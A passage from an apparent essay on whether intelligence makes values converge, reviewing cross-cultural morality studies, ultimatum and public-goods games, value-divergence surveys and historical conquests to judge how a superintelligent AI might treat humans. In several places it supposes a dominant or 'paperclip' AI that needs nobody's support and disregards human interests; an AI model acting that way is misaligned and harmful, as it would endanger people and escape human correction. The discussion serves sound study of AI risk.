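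Most social animals also live among rivals of roughly their own strength. The strongest chimpanzee has to sleep, and a few weaker ones can kill him if they act together, so he needs allies. Several AIs of similar power would have the same problem, so they might develop reputations, treaties and ways to punish cheats, as players do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A superintelligence dealing with humans might be more like the cuckoo chick, whose foster parents can do nothing to it.

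The ability to copy itself would remove another reason for an AI to value others. An animal that loses a skilled partner may take years to find a replacement, or never find one, whereas an AI that needed a good engineer could copy its best one in minutes. The AI would still benefit from variety, because identical minds make the same mistakes, but it could design that variety for its own purposes.

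A large AI system would still have to divide up work, pass information between distant parts, and stop altered copies from spreading at the expense of the rest, much as a body has to control cancer. The biological record is good evidence that such a system would develop something like an immune system or the egg-policing of honeybees. These methods keep order within a system, and they would work equally well if its goal were to make paperclips.

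## What human history shows about convergence

Human societies, like honeybee colonies, keep order among their members, but people can also say what they think is right. If intelligence leads towards cooperative goals, societies that developed far apart should value similar things, and their values should become more alike as they learn more.

### What almost every society praises

According to the theory of morality-as-cooperation, moral rules are solutions to the problems of living together. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) uses game theory to derive seven kinds of behaviour that every society would consider good if the theory is right: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property.

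They tested this on 60 societies from an archive of anthropologists' reports, sampled to limit how much the societies had influenced each other. At least one trained observer had stayed in each society for more than a year and knew the language. Coders read 3,460 paragraphs and noted whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who reportedly admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody.

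Respect for property appeared as a moral value in 90 per cent of the societies, helping relatives in 78 per cent, and fair division in only 15 per cent. The low figures probably reflect gaps in the reports more than disapproval, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven values.

The method made approval easy to find, because a phrase such as "family loyalty" counted as a positive judgement by itself. Two of the three coders were also authors of the study, and the third at first disagreed with them about many paragraphs. But the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph expressed a value, never about whether the judgement was positive or negative. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023) warns that studies of this kind suffer from missing data and unrepresentative samples.

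In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to analyse the texts. They listed words connected with each value, such as "gallant" for bravery and "birthright" for property, and scored each value by how often its words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. Region accounted for at most about 6 per cent of the variation in any value's score.

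Counting words is a crude way to detect values, however. When Alfano and colleagues tested the method on paragraphs that people had already coded, it identified 579 as about family values, but only 110 were. It also found fair division in 58 per cent of the original 60 societies, whereas human readers found it in 15 per cent. The larger study therefore covers many more societies but is much less precise.

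It also found apparent exceptions. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and treat healers as their heroes. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and some Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses. Alfano and colleagues interpret the admired thefts as cases where respect for courage outweighed respect for property.

Societies agree mainly about how to treat insiders, so stealing from an enemy may not violate the shared values. Curry and colleagues told their coders to count going to war for one's group, favouring its members and taking revenge as examples of the seven values. They defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". An army that conquered its neighbours, obeyed its general and divided the plunder fairly could satisfy all seven.

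Societies also differ in which value they put first when two conflict. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should follow what is right, even against his father. The philosopher David Wong, who gives this example in a comment on Curry and colleagues, doubts that any framework can justify a single correct answer to every such conflict.

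Even within one society, people tend to prefer the version of a value that benefits them. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on the study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide their earnings in proportion to work, while the other preferred an equal split.

### The same games in different places

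Praise requires no sacrifice, so economists also study what people will give up. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a stranger part of a sum of money. If the stranger rejects the offer, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

Students in industrialised countries offer 40 to 45 per cent on average, but they may do so out of prudence rather than kindness. They reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time, so a student who has $100 and offers $20 can expect to keep $40, compared with $50 from an equal split that nobody rejects.

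*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) describes ultimatum games played in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, usually for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru to 57 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga players rejected only one offer, although more than three-quarters of the offers were below 30 per cent. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected about a quarter of all offers. In Papua New Guinea, the Au and Gnau often rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it.

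No society behaved as pure self-interest predicts, and in several of them people offered more than they needed to avoid rejection. This is good evidence that people everywhere care about more than their own gain. But offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more in markets, and in those where they gained more by working together in daily life. Individual differences in age, sex and wealth did not consistently explain people's behaviour.

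Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found large differences even among people with similar education. They had 1,120 students in 16 cities play an anonymous game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a shared project, which paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token in it. If all four contributed everything, each ended with 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. A player who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything ended with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44.

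In one version of the game, players could see what the others had given and pay one token to destroy three of another player's. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
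| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment worked well in Boston because players there used it mostly against people who gave less than they did. In Muscat and Athens, players also punished people who gave as much as they did, or more. The more a city's players did this, the less they contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Revenge probably explains much of this punishment, since players who had just lost tokens to punishment punished generous players more harshly in the next round. Such punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were readier to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging.

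The students all faced the same rules and were similar in age and background, which makes it harder to attribute the results to anything other than the societies they came from, although students in one city do not represent a whole country. Giving agents the power to punish cheats does not ensure that they will use it against cheats. If several AIs had to police each other, the outcome might depend heavily on the habits they started with.

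### National values moving apart

People know far more about each other than they did forty years ago, and most countries have grown richer. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) tested whether these changes had brought countries' values closer together. It used surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, put each country's average answer to each of 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured the spread between countries.

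The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. The largest increase was 141 per cent, for whether homosexuality is justifiable. When the surveys first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest surveys, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. Countries close to each other became more alike, so the world was dividing into regions rather than into 76 separate cultures.

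Greater wealth had different effects in different places. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both places, from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, but the gap between them grew by half. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada, which almost closed the gap on that question.

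The questions on which countries moved furthest apart are about personal freedom, not about cooperating with other societies. So these results are stronger evidence against a general convergence of values than against a shared interest in peace or trade.

### The expanding circle

Over several centuries, the case for moral convergence looks stronger. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that human concern began with relatives and members of a small group, and that reasoning has widened it. Someone who wants the group's support has to offer reasons the others can accept, and "because it benefits me" will not persuade them. Once people start looking for impartial reasons, they find it hard to explain why those reasons should stop at the edge of the tribe, the nation or, in Singer's view, the species.

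The abolition of slavery is probably the best example. Slavery was common for thousands of years, and Aristotle defended it. European slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound across the Atlantic. But Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. In 1888 Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last in the world.

The moral circle can also shrink, sometimes within a few years. Germany had some of the world's best universities when its Nazi government stripped German Jews of citizenship. That government went on to murder about six million Jews across Europe. In Rwanda in 1994, many people killed neighbours they had lived beside for years.

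Growing knowledge has had mixed effects on how people treat animals. Few people now doubt that pigs feel pain, and many countries have laws against cruelty. But people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them raised on factory farms that depend on modern science for their feed, drugs and machinery. The treatment of farm animals may be a better guide than the abolition of slavery to how an AI would treat people, because farm animals, unlike enslaved people, cannot argue their case or organise a revolt.

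### What causes moral change

Singer's explanation, that people came to reason better, fits part of the history of abolition. Many British campaigners had nothing to gain from ending slavery, and ending it was expensive for the country. In 1833 Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, though it paid the enslaved people nothing. But the arguments against slavery were much older than abolition. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, condemned the owning of human beings, but slavery continued for more than fourteen centuries after him. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, but he owned more than 600 people during his life.

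People's values may instead follow their interests. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery as its sugar colonies became less valuable. The historian Seymour Drescher replied that the colonies were still thriving when Britain banned the slave trade. Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain by resisting it. They won independence for Haiti in 1804, and a large revolt in Jamaica began in 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted to abolish slavery.

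In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris applies this kind of explanation to all of human history. He thinks that how a society gets its energy limits how it can be organised, and that each kind of organisation rewards certain values. In small bands of foragers, people did best if they valued equality but were ready to settle disputes violently. Large farming societies rewarded people who accepted hierarchy and used less violence. Societies that burn fossil fuels favour equality again and tolerate even less violence.

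On this account, moral change need not keep moving in one direction. In *Fueling Value Change*, a review of Morris's book, Ranalli (2016) explains that tolerance of violence falls as societies capture more energy per person, but tolerance of hierarchy rises with farming and falls only with fossil fuels. Someone in 1700 who extended the trend of the previous 10,000 years would have predicted more kings and slaves. Morris thinks new energy sources will very likely make today's most cherished values stop being useful.

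If he is right, the values of an AI society would depend on what it needed and from whom. Modern economies need educated workers who can move between jobs, which may be one reason people in them favour equality. An economy run by machines would not need such workers. However, Canada and Hong Kong have similar incomes but different values, so a society's economy probably limits its values without fully determining them.

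Norms also spread because powerful societies impose them or because other societies copy successful ones. After banning its own slave trade, Britain used its navy against other countries' slave ships. In 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil outlawed the trade within months. Britain used its power for a good cause, but European countries had earlier used theirs to spread slavery across the Atlantic. The near-universal ban on slavery today is therefore not evidence that nearly 200 governments each reasoned their way to it.

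These explanations can all be partly true. Campaigners persuaded the British public, revolts made slavery more expensive, and the navy spread abolition. Of the three, better reasoning gives the most direct ground for hope about AI, since a superintelligence would presumably reason very well. But Singer's process starts with someone who needs the support of a group. A paperclip AI that needed nobody's support would have no reason to justify itself to anyone.

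### When strong societies met weak ones

The Spanish conquest of the Americas provides a well-documented case of moral argument against a powerful society's conduct. Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar who had once used forced labour himself, spent decades reporting the settlers' cruelty to the crown. In 1542 the crown issued the New Laws, which banned the enslavement of Indigenous people and barred settlers from bequeathing their rights to labour and tribute.

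Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the king's viceroy. The crown withdrew the rule about heirs. The ban on enslavement survived, but settlers often evaded it. By the early seventeenth century, the Indigenous population of Mexico had fallen by perhaps 90 per cent. Most died from diseases the Spaniards had brought unintentionally, but forced labour and displacement made the epidemics worse.

The crown had its own reasons to listen to Las Casas. It feared that the settlers would become independent lords, and it wanted living subjects who could pay taxes. Even with the king's support, the reformers had limited success against people who profited from the abuse and lived an ocean away.

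The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, followed a law that forbade killing and had settled their quarrels without war for centuries. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived with guns on a European ship. At a meeting, some of the younger Moriori men wanted to fight, but the group decided to keep their law and offer to share the islands. The newcomers killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. The Moriori population fell from roughly 1,700 in 1835 to 101 in 1862.

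The Moriori and Māori descended from the same Polynesian settlers and had lived apart for only a few hundred years. In that time the Moriori had given up war, while the Māori had fought many wars. The Moriori law worked as long as everyone on the islands followed it, but it gave the Māori newcomers no reason to do so. Slavery on the islands ended in 1863, when a British magistrate ordered the remaining captives released.

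The Moriori were released, and Indigenous people in Spanish America got what protection they had, because a government could challenge the people harming them. Humans facing a single dominant AI would have no such government to turn to. If there were several powerful AIs, one might restrain another, but it would need a reason to take the humans' side.

Strong societies do sometimes restrain themselves. India, with over 1.4 billion people, could easily take North Sentinel Island from the small group of hunter-gatherers who live there. Instead, it forbids outsiders to approach, and it did not retaliate when the islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018. India gives up very little by leaving the island alone, so its restraint resembles the slight kindness that Christiano hopes for in an AI.

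India's policy also came after a disaster on the neighbouring islands. After British colonisation began there in 1858, the Great Andamanese fell from several thousand people to a few dozen, largely because of disease. People can learn from such a case and treat the next group better. But humanity would have only one chance to be treated well, so an AI that learned this way would have to learn from the history of others.

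### One species as evidence

All these societies consist of people, whose brains grow from nearly the same genes. Most have also traded or fought with their neighbours, so the same value in two places may have a single origin. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not completely solve this problem. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a set of related ones is worth:

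n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ is the average correlation between them. If ρ is 0.1, 60 societies provide about as much evidence as 9 independent ones. Increasing the sample to 256 raises this only to about 10, and adding more societies could not raise it above 10.

Even a count of 9 cases is too high if the aim is to learn about minds in general, because every society in the sample consists of creatures that have long childhoods and need each other's help. These societies are closer to a single case, just as thousands of ant species count as one origin of colony life.

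Disagreement between societies is better evidence about convergence than their shared praise for cooperation. If human nature makes that praise 90 per cent likely whether or not intelligence makes goals converge, observing it is not evidence either way. But if lasting disagreement about many other values is 80 per cent likely without convergence and only 40 per cent likely with it, observing that disagreement halves the odds of convergence. These probabilities are only illustrative, but if people with almost identical brains don't reach the same values, minds built quite differently seem less likely to do so.

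Some of the disagreement may be about means rather than final goals. A family that farms alone and a family that hunts whales with its neighbours may both want food, safety and respect, but need different rules to get them. We cannot tell from the ultimatum game whether societies differ in their final goals or only in their means, because offers don't reveal people's reasons for making them. The differences between societies are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that intelligence leads everyone to the same rules than against the claim that people share some basic goals.

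### Whether agreement needs more time

People who expect convergence can reply that it is too early to judge. People disagreed about the motion of the planets for thousands of years before better instruments and mathematics settled the matter. Parfit pointed out in 1984 that many people had begun to study non-religious ethics systematically only a few decades earlier, so the lack of agreement was no reason to give up hope. Jackson and Medvedev similarly suggest that countries such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich long enough to become less religious.

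A gap between countries can grow even if they will eventually agree. Suppose the share of people who accept divorce follows the same curve in every country, 1/(1 + e^(−t/10)), where t is the number of years after half the people have accepted it, and that one country is 20 years behind another. Ten years before the leading country reaches its halfway point, the gap is 22 percentage points. Twenty years later it has grown to 46 points, and after another twenty years it is back to 22, so a survey that covered only the first twenty years would show the countries diverging.

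Divergence in the real surveys has slowed. This would happen near the widest point of such a gap, but also if countries were settling into permanently different values. The countries are not all following the same path. In Pakistan, support for obedience in children rose, rather than falling later than in other countries. Average support for personal freedom across Asian and African countries stayed about the same for four decades, even though many Asian countries became much richer. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth and power may lead some societies to reaffirm their own traditions.

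People who have had time to study ethics have not agreed either. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, about a third favoured each of the three main moral theories, which are based on consequences, duties or virtues. They may agree one day, but the reply would be more convincing with an estimate of how long this should take.

An AI might do in a week the thinking that took people centuries, but this would lead it to similar values only if people reached theirs mainly by thinking. If trade, revolts and naval power caused much of the change in people's values, an AI that had never depended on anyone might not reach the same values, however long it thought.
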